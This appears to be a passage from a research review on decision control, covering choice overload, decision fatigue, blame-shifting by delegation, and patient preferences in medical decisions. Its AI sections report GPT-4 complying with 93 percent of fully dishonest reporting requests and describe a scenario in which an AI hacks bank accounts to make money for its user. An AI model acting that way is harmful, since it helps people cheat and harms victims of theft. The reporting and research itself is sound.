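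The minority therefore shows that many people would rather not make some decisions, but not that they dislike control itself.

### Beyond students and small stakes

The earliest of these experiments mostly tested students, but later ones used broader samples. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz tested large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found that many people would rather choose for themselves even when choosing brings no benefit, so this preference is not limited to students. It was much stronger in some countries than in others, which makes one country's result a poor guide to another's.

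The small stakes are a more serious limitation. In Zurich, control was worth about 27 points on average, or 1.60 Swiss francs. In the online experiment, 67 points were worth less than seven pence. Control may become more valuable as the stakes rise, as it did when Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs, but even the doubled payoffs were small.

The delegates in these experiments were also no better at the task than the people who might have delegated to them. The agent in the project game paid the same price for effort as the principal, and the stranger in the lottery experiment knew nothing useful about the lotteries. People would have a practical reason to delegate to an expert, and they might also find giving up control less unpleasant, because someone who defers to a surgeon doesn't have to admit to being less competent than an equal.

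These experiments also involve little regret or blame. A student who picks a losing lottery loses a few francs and need not tell anyone, while a patient who picks the wrong operation may live with the result for years and have to explain the choice to their family. If the burden of regret and blame grows faster with the stakes than the value of control does, someone who would pay to choose their own lottery might also pay to avoid choosing an operation.

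## Experiments on having too many options

In experiments that put a price on the right to decide, people choose whether to make a decision themselves or leave it to someone else. In a larger body of research, participants make the choice themselves, and researchers vary the number of options. These studies test for choice overload, in which adding options makes people less likely to choose, less satisfied or less confident.

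### Jams, essays and chocolates

The best-known experiment took place at Draeger's, a California grocery store that stocked more than 300 varieties of jam. The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, who published the results in 2000, set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for a dollar off jam.

The larger display attracted more people but sold less jam. *How Much Choice is Too Much?* (Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, 2003) recounts that 60 percent of passers-by stopped at the table with 24 jams and 40 percent at the table with 6. Among the 249 people who stopped, 3 percent of those who saw the large display bought jam, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the small one. The large display may have drawn more people who were only curious, but that can't explain the whole gap, because about 2 of every 100 passers-by bought jam when there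 were 24 varieties and about 12 did when there were 6.

In a second experiment, 193 students could earn extra credit by writing an essay. Seventy-four percent of those offered 6 topics wrote an essay, compared with 60 percent of those offered 30. The students offered 6 topics also wrote slightly better essays.

In a third experiment, 67 people chose a chocolate to taste from a selection of 6 or 30. Those with 30 options enjoyed choosing more but also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those with 6 options. At the end, 12 percent of the group with 30 options took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48 percent of the group with 6.

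### Failed replications and a zero average

Other researchers found similar effects with pens, gift boxes and coffee, but three attempts to repeat the original experiments failed. Benjamin Scheibehenne tested 504 shoppers at a jam table in an upscale German supermarket and found almost no difference between 6 jams and 24. He also tried jelly beans with 66 people, and Rainer Greifeneder tried exotic chocolates with 80. In both cases the larger selection did slightly better, though the samples were too small to show that this was more than chance.

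The new experiments differed slightly from the originals in procedure and culture. But if such small differences can remove the effect, the original results are a poor guide to what will happen in another store, as the economist Jason Collins pointed out in *Not the jam study again* (2014).

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. Some experiments had several versions, so there were 63 comparisons, typically between about 6 options and 24 to 30. Effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's responses vary. Positive numbers mean overload, and negative numbers mean people did better with more options. The original jam result was 0.77. The average of all 63 was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.12.

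Published articles reported more choice overload than unpublished manuscripts, and earlier experiments reported more than later ones. Journals may have favored this surprising result at first, which would make the early evidence look stronger than it was.

An average effect near zero could mean that the number of options rarely matters, or that extra options help some people and harm others. In a 2003 experiment by Alexander Chernev, people who already had an ideal chocolate in mind did better with 16 chocolates than with 4, an effect of −0.36. People without an ideal did worse with 16, an effect of 0.72. If the experiment had included twice as many people with an ideal as without one, the average effect would have been zero, even though the number of options affected both groups.

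The 63 results varied more than chance would easily explain. Most of this variation disappeared when Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the 12 most extreme results, six from each end. Leaving out extremes always reduces variation, but the size of the drop suggests large effects in either direction may be uncommon.

### When more options do harm

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 observations from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

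- a difficult task, for example because time is short. In one small experiment, people in a hurry were much less satisfied after choosing from 30 chocolates than from 6, an effect of 1.21. For people who could take their time, the effect was only 0.08.
- a complex set of options, in which none stands out. Choosing among 30 hotels is easy if one is the cheapest, the nearest and the best rated, and hard if each is better in some way.
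- uncertain preferences, as with the people who had no ideal chocolate in mind.
- a goal of choosing with little effort. Forty cameras can be a burden to someone who just needs to buy one, and a pleasure to someone who is browsing.

After accounting for these conditions, Chernev and colleagues found that adding options had a significant overall effect. This conflicts less with the earlier average than it seems to, because Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged over whatever mix of conditions researchers had happened to study. They too found that people with expertise or clear preferences benefit from more options.

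Neither analysis shows how often people suffer from choice overload in everyday life. Researchers often chose exotic jams and unfamiliar chocolates so that participants wouldn't already have a favorite, whereas most shoppers know which coffee they like.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, try to explain why the results conflict. They argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, and that the peak varies by person and task. It comes at a larger number of options when people are familiar with the products, and at a smaller number when they are under time pressure.

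Suppose satisfaction peaks at a certain number of options and falls off equally on both sides, and an experiment compares 6 options with 24. If the peak is at 10, the group with 6 is closer to it and will be happier, so the researchers find overload. If the peak is at 20, the group with 24 will be happier. If it is at 15, both groups are 9 options away from it and the researchers find no difference, even though both groups would have been happier with 15 options.

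Zhang and Xu use mathematical analysis and simulations to argue that the pattern of conflicting results would be unlikely if satisfaction only rose or only fell as the number of options grew. The argument is indirect because nearly all the experiments compared just two menu sizes, which is too few to show whether satisfaction changes direction. But it is consistent with the common finding that people prefer a few options to a single one, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of choosing.

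Recent experiments have also had mixed results. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes the largest, by Xiaoyang Long and colleagues (2024), which covered more than 1.6 million shoppers on the Chinese platform Alibaba. When a shopper asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes, an automated message recommended that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Shoppers bought most when they saw two products, and less when they saw three or four. About two-thirds of the drop came from people who didn't start a new search.

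Four products are hardly too many to compare, and these shoppers were already on a site with an enormous range. They may have thought the longer messages were advertising, or lost interest in the item they had asked about. The drop was larger for expensive products and on workdays, which fits better with the idea that people avoid effort or the risk of a mistake.

Other recent studies found that more options helped. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* reports that people were more likely to try a mental health exercise, and more satisfied with their decision, when they could choose from 4 or 16 exercises than when they got only one. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* (2025) describes a study of 402 American primary care physicians, in which 62 percent chose a better treatment when software suggested two or more alternatives,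 compared with 44 percent when it suggested one. Part of that gain may be because a longer list of good treatments gives a physician more ways to pick one.

### Fund menus in retirement plans

Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues looked for choice overload in a decision with much higher stakes, saving for retirement. In an American 401(k) plan, employees decide how much of their pay to save and pick investments from their employer's menu. The researchers studied 793,794 employees in 647 plans that offered between 2 and 59 funds in 2001.

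About 71 percent of these employees saved something. Participation was roughly 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on the menu, after adjusting for pay, age, years of service, the employer's contributions and other differences. This gap is much smaller than the one at the jam table, but each employee it represents may have lost years of tax relief and employer contributions.

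However, employers don't add funds at random. A company might add funds because a few keen investors ask for them, while most of their colleagues have no interest in saving. The adjustments can't fully rule out explanations like this.

Most people who did save seem to have coped with long menus by ignoring most of the funds. In *Offering Versus Choice by 401(k) Plan Participants*, Jiang and Huberman found that savers typically used three or four funds, however many their plan offered. Long menus may still have affected which funds they picked. TIAA's *The Effects of Choice Proliferation on Retirement Savings Behavior* (2008) reports that savers with more funds to choose from were more likely to avoid stocks and use bond and money market funds.

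Shorter menus can also save people money. When one large employer shortened its menu of 401(k) funds, its employees ended up in funds with lower fees and less trading, which saved them an average of $9,400 over 20 years, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *401(k) Investment Options*. These savings don't show that the employees wanted a shorter menu.

The link between menu size and participation may also have weakened since 2001. *Bigger is Better in 401k Plan Lineups*, in 401(k) Specialist, reports that a later study of 500 plans by the investment firm Morningstar concluded that larger menus now work better. Morningstar sells services to such plans, so it has an interest in the result, but its explanation is plausible. Many plans now enroll workers automatically, including 61 percent of those in Vanguard's benchmark, so workers who find the menu daunting can save without choosing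 from it.

### Too few options

Experiments on overload use menus that researchers designed, so they can't show whether people usually have too many options. In Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, Elena Reutskaja and colleagues describe surveying about 7,400 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. They asked how many options people had, and how many they would ideally have, when choosing soft drinks, cars, homes, physicians, jobs and education.

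People had fewer options than they wanted 51 percent of the time, the right number 35 percent of the time and too many 14 percent of the time. In India and Russia, they had too many only 5 or 6 percent of the time. Americans reported overload more often, but mainly for soft drinks and homes. Having too few options was associated with a larger drop in satisfaction than having too many. In some areas of life in China and Japan, having too many was not associated with any drop in satisfaction.

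These answers have weaknesses too. People can name an ideal number without having to choose from that many options, and they may not foresee how they would feel if they did. The shoppers at Draeger's were also attracted to the display of 24 jams. People who say they have too few options may also mean that the existing ones are bad. A family that can find only three affordable apartments, all of them damp, might ask for ten when one dry apartment would be enough.

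Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that people in general feel burdened by choice. In most of the countries and areas of life it covered, complaints about having too little choice were more common than complaints about having too much.

### Does choosing wear people out?

Making many choices in a row might also be a burden. According to the theory of decision fatigue, each decision uses up some of a person's limited mental resources, so later decisions get worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces the idea to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. If the theory is right, people tired from deciding should rely more on shortcuts, such as picking the safest option or leaving things as they are.

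In a study of Israeli parole hearings, judges were much more likely to release prisoners whose cases came up early in the day or just after a meal break. Critics replied that the study probably overestimated the effect. Researchers later found a similar pattern among physicians, who prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on.

Time of day is a poor measure of fatigue, however, because the cases may also change over the day. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied a Swedish telephone service where nurses judge how urgently callers need care. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1 percent at around midnight. People who call at midnight may be sicker, so the difference may not come from tired nurses being more cautious.

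The researchers therefore compared nurses who were taking calls from the same queue at the same time. In the early afternoon, those on the morning shift had worked for six and a half hours and handled about 26 calls on average, while those on the afternoon shift had just started. A journal had approved the hypotheses and methods before the researchers saw the data, so they couldn't search for a favorable comparison.

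If decision fatigue were real, nurses at the end of their shift should have given higher ratings and more often chosen their most common rating for that type of complaint. Both differences were tiny. A second test compared calls just before and just after breaks and found slight differences in the opposite direction from the prediction. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

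The nurses use software that guides them through each call, which might protect them from fatigue, so other jobs may differ. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, and The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?* reports that 45 percent of the tests found a significant effect. That is far more than chance would produce, but many studies in this field share the problem with time of day, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

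Being busy seems to affect decisions more clearly than having already made many of them. Handel (2026) found that, among similar patients, the same emergency physicians admitted 28 percent more to the hospital under the heaviest mental load than under the lightest. This is evidence that people decide differently when they have too much to think about at once, but the effect might end as soon as the pressure eases.

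### Wanting fewer options or wanting a delegate

A customer who prefers a choice of 6 jams to a choice of 24 still wants to pick the jam. In the delegation inequality, a longer menu raises the effort of deciding, c, and perhaps the expected regret, r, but comparing menus of different lengths doesn't measure v, the intrinsic value of control.

These studies rarely let people delegate the choice. In the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed, people who didn't choose got a default or nothing. Employees who stayed out of their retirement plan didn't appoint someone else to pick their funds. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues suggest that people may hand a choice to an expert when it seems to require expertise, but they could not test this with their data.

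Iyengar and Lepper's chocolate experiment came closest to testing delegation, because a separate group of 67 people tasted a chocolate that somebody else had picked. They rated it 4.9 out of 7, which was lower than the rating from people who chose from 30 chocolates, and only 10 percent took chocolates as payment. Facing too many options was no worse than having no choice. But nobody had asked these people whether they wanted to give up the choice, and whoever picked the chocolate didn't know their tastes, so they might have been happier leaving the choice to a friend.

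The Swedish nurses consulted a colleague or an outside expert on 18 percent of calls. Nurses near the end of a shift did so about as often as those who had just begun. If hours of deciding made people want to share the burden, nurses late in a shift should have consulted others more often, although asking for advice is not the same as delegating.

Preferring fewer options can still involve giving up some control, because someone else has to choose which options to offer. A shopper who is glad to see only 6 jams has let the store rule out the other 18, much as some participants in Salgado's experiment let a computer shorten their list of lotteries.

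Researchers could test how much of a decision people would give up by offering those with a long menu a choice of a shorter menu, a recommendation or a delegate who decides for them. If most took the recommendation, that would suggest they wanted help choosing but were content to make the final decision themselves.

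## Experiments on escaping regret, responsibility and blame

Some experiments let people hand a choice to another person, a coin or a machine, and vary how much regret or blame they would face for making it themselves.

### Regret over one's own choices

Some people would rather receive the better of two options than choose between them. They get the same thing either way, so they must dislike something about choosing. In *Psychological Determinants of Decision Attitude*, Beattie and colleagues (1994) call this preference decision aversion. They found it in some hypothetical scenarios, but in others people wanted to choose even though choosing couldn't get them anything better. Those who preferred not to choose seemed to expect regret, fear blame or want to treat people equally. For example, an aunt with one concert ticket and two nieces might be relieved if the ticket were already assigned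 to one of them.

Steffel and Williams (2018), in *Delegating Decisions*, tested whether people delegate to avoid regret. They reasoned that choosing between similar options is harder and leaves more room for regret than choosing when one option is clearly better. In one experiment, 366 students could pick a free pair of earphones or let the experimenter pick. Only 11 percent delegated when the options were silver earbuds and black over-the-head headphones, compared with 28 percent when the options were silver earbuds and grey earbuds.

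Students choosing between silver and grey may not have cared which they got, so Steffel and Williams varied the importance of a choice separately from its difficulty. They asked 815 people to imagine choosing a new doctor, with the option of letting their current doctor choose for them. When each candidate was better in one important way, 44 percent delegated, compared with 29 percent when one candidate was clearly better. Delegation did not differ significantly between people who could switch doctors freely and people who had to keep the new one for a year. But this was a weak test of importance, because people rated the year-long choice only slightly more important, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 4.6.

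People may also delegate because they think someone else will choose better. In another experiment, people imagined choosing between two foreign films and could ask a friend to pick. If they liked the films about equally, 79 percent would delegate to a friend who had seen both, and 54 percent to a friend who had seen neither. If they liked one film much more, the figures were 57 and 30 percent. So expertise matters, but people also delegate hard choices to someone with little of it. That friend could still take some of the responsibility, but might also know what they usually enjoy.

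Steffel and Williams then compared regret with disappointment. People can be disappointed by a bad result whoever caused it, but they regret it only if they feel responsible. Among 823 people who imagined choosing an ice cream, those who expected more regret were more inclined to delegate. Expected disappointment was linked to delegating only through expected regret. Steffel and Williams conclude that people delegate mainly to avoid responsibility for a bad choice.

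In their own analysis, regret played a smaller part than this suggests. Harder choices led to more delegation mostly because they felt more difficult, and the effect through regret was several times smaller. Some of these people may have wanted to avoid effort. In another experiment with the same problem, students imagined a neck injury and had to decide whether to have surgery. Twenty percent would leave the decision to the doctor when the description was in plain language, compared with 38 percent when it was in medical jargon. The jargon may have made them more afraid of a mistake, but it also made the options harder to read and may have reminded them how much more the doctor knew.

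Delegating removes only part of the responsibility people feel. In a pilot study, people imagined disliking an ice cream and rated how responsible they would feel. The average was 5.9 out of 7 if they had chosen the flavor and 4.5 if they had asked the server to choose. Even in the second case, they held themselves more responsible than the server.

### Delegates and long menus

Steffel and Williams also tested whether a delegate can relieve choice overload. They asked students to imagine shopping for tea, and 132 gave usable answers. Without a salesperson, fewer would buy from a range of 30 teas (37 percent) than from a range of 6 (64 percent). When a salesperson offered to help, more would buy from the large range (86 percent) than from the small one (61 percent).

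Students who used the salesperson named the teas they were considering, then agreed to buy whichever one the salesperson recommended. They gave up the final choice but still ruled out the teas they didn't want.

These results seem to conflict with earlier research in which most people preferred to choose for themselves, even when choosing was painful. Steffel and Williams point out that the earlier researchers usually decided who would choose. People may resent having a choice taken from them but still be glad to give it away. Even so, most people in the experiments with real products kept the choice. In a jelly bean tasting, 17 percent let the experimenter pick for them when there were 5 flavors, and 28 percent did when there were 25.

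### Letting chance decide

People can also avoid a decision by leaving it to chance. In *Flipping a coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) found that participants often chose a lottery between two allocations when they could have had one of them for certain.

One of their methods was to ask participants for several decisions without telling them which one would count (Toulouse School of Economics seminar announcement, 2013). Many participants contradicted themselves. Picking A in one answer and B in another is in effect a coin flip, and someone who prefers A would do better to pick it every time. The contradictions could be due to carelessness, but in a separate test some participants openly chose a random draw over a better option they could have had for certain.

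Dwenger and colleagues found a similar pattern in records from Germany's central clearinghouse for university admissions, and it substantially affected where applicants ended up. An earlier version of the paper, *Flipping a Coin: Theory and Evidence*, explains the results with a theory of responsibility aversion, in which people like randomness because it means they didn't decide. The theory fits the experiments better than the admissions records, because applicants who contradicted themselves may have misunderstood the procedure.

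If people use chance to avoid responsibility, they may not want anyone, including themselves, to have authority over the decision. In that case, they are not looking for someone who knows better or who will take the blame.

### Choosing for other people

People can find responsibility harder to bear when someone else will live with the result. Steffel and Williams studied this with Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham in 2016. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* reports that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it affected someone else as when it affected only themselves. The researchers found this in choices about business, hotels and meals, among others.

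Steffel's *With great power, comes great responsibility* describes several experiments that tested why people delegate choices they make for others. In one, participants who could stay anonymous to the person they were choosing for delegated less than those whose identity would be known, so fear of blame was part of the reason. But even anonymous participants delegated more when choosing for someone else than for themselves. Steffel suggests that people also dislike feeling responsible for another person's bad result, whether or not anyone finds out who chose.

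In another experiment, participants could delegate a decision to a coworker with or without relevant expertise. They generally preferred the expert, but when all the options were bad, they would delegate to anyone who could take on the responsibility and blame, expert or not.

Participants also delegated less if they would remain officially responsible for the delegate's choice. They avoided delegating to people of lower status even when those people would be officially responsible, because participants expected to get the blame themselves.

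Choosing for others made people more likely to delegate, but not to postpone the choice or flip a coin. The apparent conflict with the experiments on chance may come from whether people have to justify the decision to someone else. A university applicant has to live with the decision but may not have to explain it to anyone, so leaving it to chance may be enough. Someone who flips a coin over a colleague's hotel room may still have to explain why the colleague got the bad one.

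Beattie and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid choosing for others out of respect for the other person's right to decide. The same respect for self-determination seems to make people want to make their own choices. Someone who refuses to choose for a friend may therefore do so because they value control and think the choice belongs to the friend.

### Punishing the person who delegates

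Blame is easier to measure when people can pay to punish each other. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played a game in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could instead delegate the decision to B, who could not refuse. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

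The table gives the average number of points that players took from A and B after an unfair division. In the version with a die, A could delegate to the die instead of to B.

| How the unfair division came about | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to a die, which selected it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by delegating to B. Many players seem to have expected this. The share of players in A's role who delegated rose from 17 percent when nobody could punish to 56 percent when punishment was possible, while the share who chose the unfair division themselves fell from 66 percent to 17 percent.

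Delegating was also the most profitable choice. A player who chose the unfair division got 9 points and lost 4.27 on average, which left 4.73. A player who chose the fair division kept about 4.8 of their 5 points. Of the delegates who had to decide, 40 percent chose the unfair division, so a player who delegated got 6.6 points on average. That player lost about 0.7 and kept 5.9.

Bartling and Fischbacher ran a version with ten rounds, which gave players a chance to see through the tactic. Players still took few points from those who had delegated. The share of players who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

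Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people blame each player according to how much that player's action raised the chance of the unfair result. Based on how often players chose each action, that chance was 39 percent before anyone moved, 40 percent after A delegated, and 100 percent after B chose the unfair division, so B caused nearly all of the rise. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the result or on players' intentions.

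The responsibility measure doesn't fully explain the punishment, though. Players gave A about a quarter of the punishment after A delegated to B, far more than a rise of one percentage point would justify. The measure also assigns A all the responsibility when a die decides, because chance can't be responsible for anything. Yet people can shift some blame even to a die, which can't be punished. Players took 2.98 points from A after an unfair roll, compared with 4.64 when A chose the unfair division directly in the same version of the game.

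### Keeping control through an intermediary

In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, players who delegated gave up control, because B could choose the fair division and most players in that role did. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Lucas Coffman (2011) in which people avoided some blame without giving up control. A player could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or could take up to $10 from an intermediary, who then had to divide $10 with the recipient but keep at least as much as the player had taken. A player who took all $10 ensured that the recipient got nothing, but observers still punished this player less than one who had kept the money directly.

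John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) found that people divided money more selfishly when they could delegate the decision. They argue that the person who delegates feels less responsible, while the delegate feels that they are only carrying out orders. If so, the two can together make a selfish division that neither might have made alone.

Delegating only the announcement of a decision does not fully protect the decision maker from blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, people who received an unfair amount of money punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson who told them about the decision.

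### Cheating through a machine

A machine can hide a person's part in a decision too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die-rolling task. Participants watched ten rolls in private and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had to instruct a machine to do it in one of three ways:

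- by rules, stating which number to report for each possible roll
- by training data, picking a set of example reports that was honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest
- by a goal, setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with 75 percent when they gave the machine rules, 50 percent when they picked its training data and 15 percent when they gave it a goal.

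Participants who cheated by giving the machine rules had to state the lie, for instance by telling it to report a 6 whenever the die showed a 2, while those who cheated by giving it a goal only had to turn a dial. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make it easier for people to cheat without seeing themselves as dishonest. Nobody in the experiment could punish the participants, so they were probably protecting their own conscience more than their reputation.

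It is less clear that people delegate to a machine to get this protection. In a second experiment, 801 people could either use the machine or report the numbers themselves. Köbis and colleagues expected more of them to delegate when the instructions could be vague. Vagueness made people ask for more cheating, but about half delegated in every version.

The delegate can also be a person. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for AI systems and those for people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents complied with 42 percent of fully dishonest requests, while the AI model GPT-4 complied with 93 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently. But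 somebody who wants a delegate that won't object has a reason to prefer a machine that complies this readily.

### Whether a machine can take the blame

Other people may still blame a person who feels less guilty after using a machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a story in which an AI system makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, people rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had only told it to make money, the ratings were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI.

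Vague instructions can therefore reduce how much others blame the person who delegates, as well as that person's own guilt. However, the user in the story had an innocent goal and the AI chose the crime. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" in a die-rolling task can easily guess what the machine will do, so observers might be less forgiving of them.

When it isn't clear who did what, people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake if the other team member is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined that a team of two at a bank had made a mistake with loans, in some versions by discriminating against applicants. They gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, if the teammate was an AI than if it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The results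 suggest that people hold an AI less responsible because they think it has less freedom to act.

This fits with Carro and Lagnado's results. People blame an AI when they know it chose to do something harmful, but if they have to guess, they tend to assume the human was in charge.

Taking advice protects people from punishment less than delegating does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), a participant could keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to an environmental cause. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the participant. They spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who had been selfish without advice, 4.34 if the person had followed selfish advice and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous.

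Selfish advice thus reduced the punishment by about a fifth. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although people held those who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than those who followed a person's. Most of the punishment may have remained because the person who took the advice still made the final decision.

Blame that people assign to a machine may also shift to humans later, because an AI can't pay compensation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where an AI system had contributed to some harm. About 36 percent put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Participants often moved some of the AI's share to its user or even to the victim.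 A user who expects the blame to fall on a machine could therefore still be found at fault in court.

### Avoiding blame or avoiding control

Most of these experiments vary r, the expected regret and blame in the delegation inequality, and provide little evidence about v, the intrinsic value of control. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the threat of punishment more than tripled the share of players who delegated, which suggests that most of those who delegated wanted to avoid blame and did not mind deciding. The comparison is imperfect because players who faced no punishment could also take 9 points for certain, which gave them a financial reason to keep control.

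Steffel's experiments on official responsibility are a better test. People were less willing to delegate when they would remain officially responsible for the result. A dislike of having authority doesn't explain this, since someone else would still be making the decision. They wanted to avoid answering for the result.

People can also avoid being held responsible for a decision while keeping most of its benefits. In the Zurich game, A and B earned the same amount as each other under either division, so B had a financial reason to choose the one that paid A more. The participants who gave a machine a goal could still decide how far to favor profit over accuracy, and left only the false reporting to the machine. Both groups behaved as if they cared what happened and did not want someone else to rule over them.

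Avoiding regret is harder to separate from avoiding control. A manager can keep her authority and let a subordinate take the blame, but she can't easily stop blaming herself for a choice she made alone. Someone who wants to escape self-blame may have to give up the decision, even if they would otherwise enjoy making it. The students who let an experimenter pick their earbuds may have wanted to avoid regret, or they may not have cared much which pair they got.

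## Surveys of patients about who should decide

If people want to delegate any decision, it should be one like choosing a cancer treatment. A patient has more to regret than a student choosing earbuds, and can delegate to someone who knows far more about the options. Researchers can hardly sell the right to make such a decision in an experiment, so they have mostly asked patients who they would like to decide.

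People's answers about who should make medical decisions seem contradictory. In 2002, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, read 2,765 people several statements about doctors. Ninety-six percent agreed that they wanted their doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion (the *docaskme* item), and 52 percent of the same people agreed with the sentence "I prefer to leave decisions about my medical care up to my doctor" (the *docdecid* item).

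*Participating in decision-making at the end of life* (Engelberts, Rietjens and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 1,076 people with cancer in 11 countries who did not have long to live. Ninety-five percent wanted to be involved in decisions about their care, and 44 percent preferred the doctors to make all of them.

### Wanting to be asked without wanting to decide

Many people must have given both answers. At least 48 percent of the Americans wanted choices and also preferred to leave decisions to the doctor. Of the 409 cancer patients who wanted the doctors to make all the decisions, at least 360 also said they wanted to be involved, since only 49 patients in the survey gave any other answer to that question.

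Both answers can be sincere if these people want a voice but not the final say. *End-of-life care communications and shared decision-making in Norwegian nursing homes* describes residents who wanted the staff to inform and consult them and then make the decision. One wanted to know what the staff were doing but thought "the person who knows best should decide."

People may also have different decisions in mind. Someone with cancer might leave the dose of a drug to the doctor but want to decide whether to have another round of chemotherapy. Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber would call the first problem solving and the second decision making, and the phrase "decisions about my medical care" covers both. This explanation works less well for the patients near the end of life, because their statement was about *all* decisions. For them, being involved probably meant something less than deciding, such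 as hearing the reasons for a treatment.

Seventy-two percent of the Americans strongly agreed that they wanted choices, while only 14 percent strongly agreed that they preferred to leave decisions to the doctor, and 20 percent strongly disagreed. The strength of these answers is some evidence against a more skeptical explanation, that people agreed because agreeing is easy and few would object to a doctor who asks their opinion.

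### How the question changes the count

Other researchers have used the same sentence about leaving decisions to the doctor. Arora and McHorney (2000), in *Patient Preferences for Medical Decision Making*, analyzed answers from 2,472 Americans with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer (2020), in *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction*, used a survey of 13,902 patients at a University of Chicago hospital.

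| Survey | Statement | Agreed | Middle answer | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | leave decisions to my doctor | 52% | not offered | 47% |
| Arora and McHorney | leave decisions to my doctor | 62% | 11% | 27% |
| Ruhnke and colleagues | leave decisions to my doctor | 71% | not offered | 29% |
| Engelberts and colleagues | doctors make all the decisions | 44% | 14% | 42% |

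Some of the variation comes from who answered. The Chicago patients were all in the hospital, and more than half had no education beyond high school.

The results also depend on how surveys treat undecided people. Arora and McHorney left out the 11 percent who were uncertain, which raised the share who preferred to leave decisions to the doctor from 62 to 69 percent. Doing the same with the patients near the end of life would raise their share from 44 percent to a majority of 51 percent. The General Social Survey had no middle answer, but 28 percent of people agreed or disagreed only slightly. If they had all picked a middle answer, 37 percent would have agreed and 34 percent would have disagreed.

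Answers change more when people can say that they want to share the decision. *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making* describes a study of 5,315 Americans who learned they had lung or colorectal cancer between 2003 and 2005, soon after the General Social Survey. Fifty-eight percent preferred to share decisions with their doctors and 36 percent to control decisions themselves, which leaves about 6 percent who wanted the doctor to be in control. Serious illness would more likely make people defer to doctors than make them independent, so the extra answer probably explains much of the difference between 52 percent and 6 percent.

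Survey wording can also make people look more deferential. In *Who wants to be involved in health care decisions*, 66 percent of people in England and 70 percent in Sweden wanted a health professional to decide on their treatment. Only 13 and 10 percent wanted to make their own decisions and not rely on a professional. Somebody who wanted to hear a doctor's advice and then decide might have rejected the second option because it seems to rule out advice.

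### The Control Preferences Scale

The Control Preferences Scale, which Lesley Degner and colleagues published in the 1990s, separates some of these views. Patients pick the statement closest to what they want. In the version that *Clinician and cancer patient views on patient participation in treatment decision-making* gives, the five options are roughly:

- I make the decision.
- I make the decision after seriously considering my doctor's opinion.
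- My doctor and I make the decision together.
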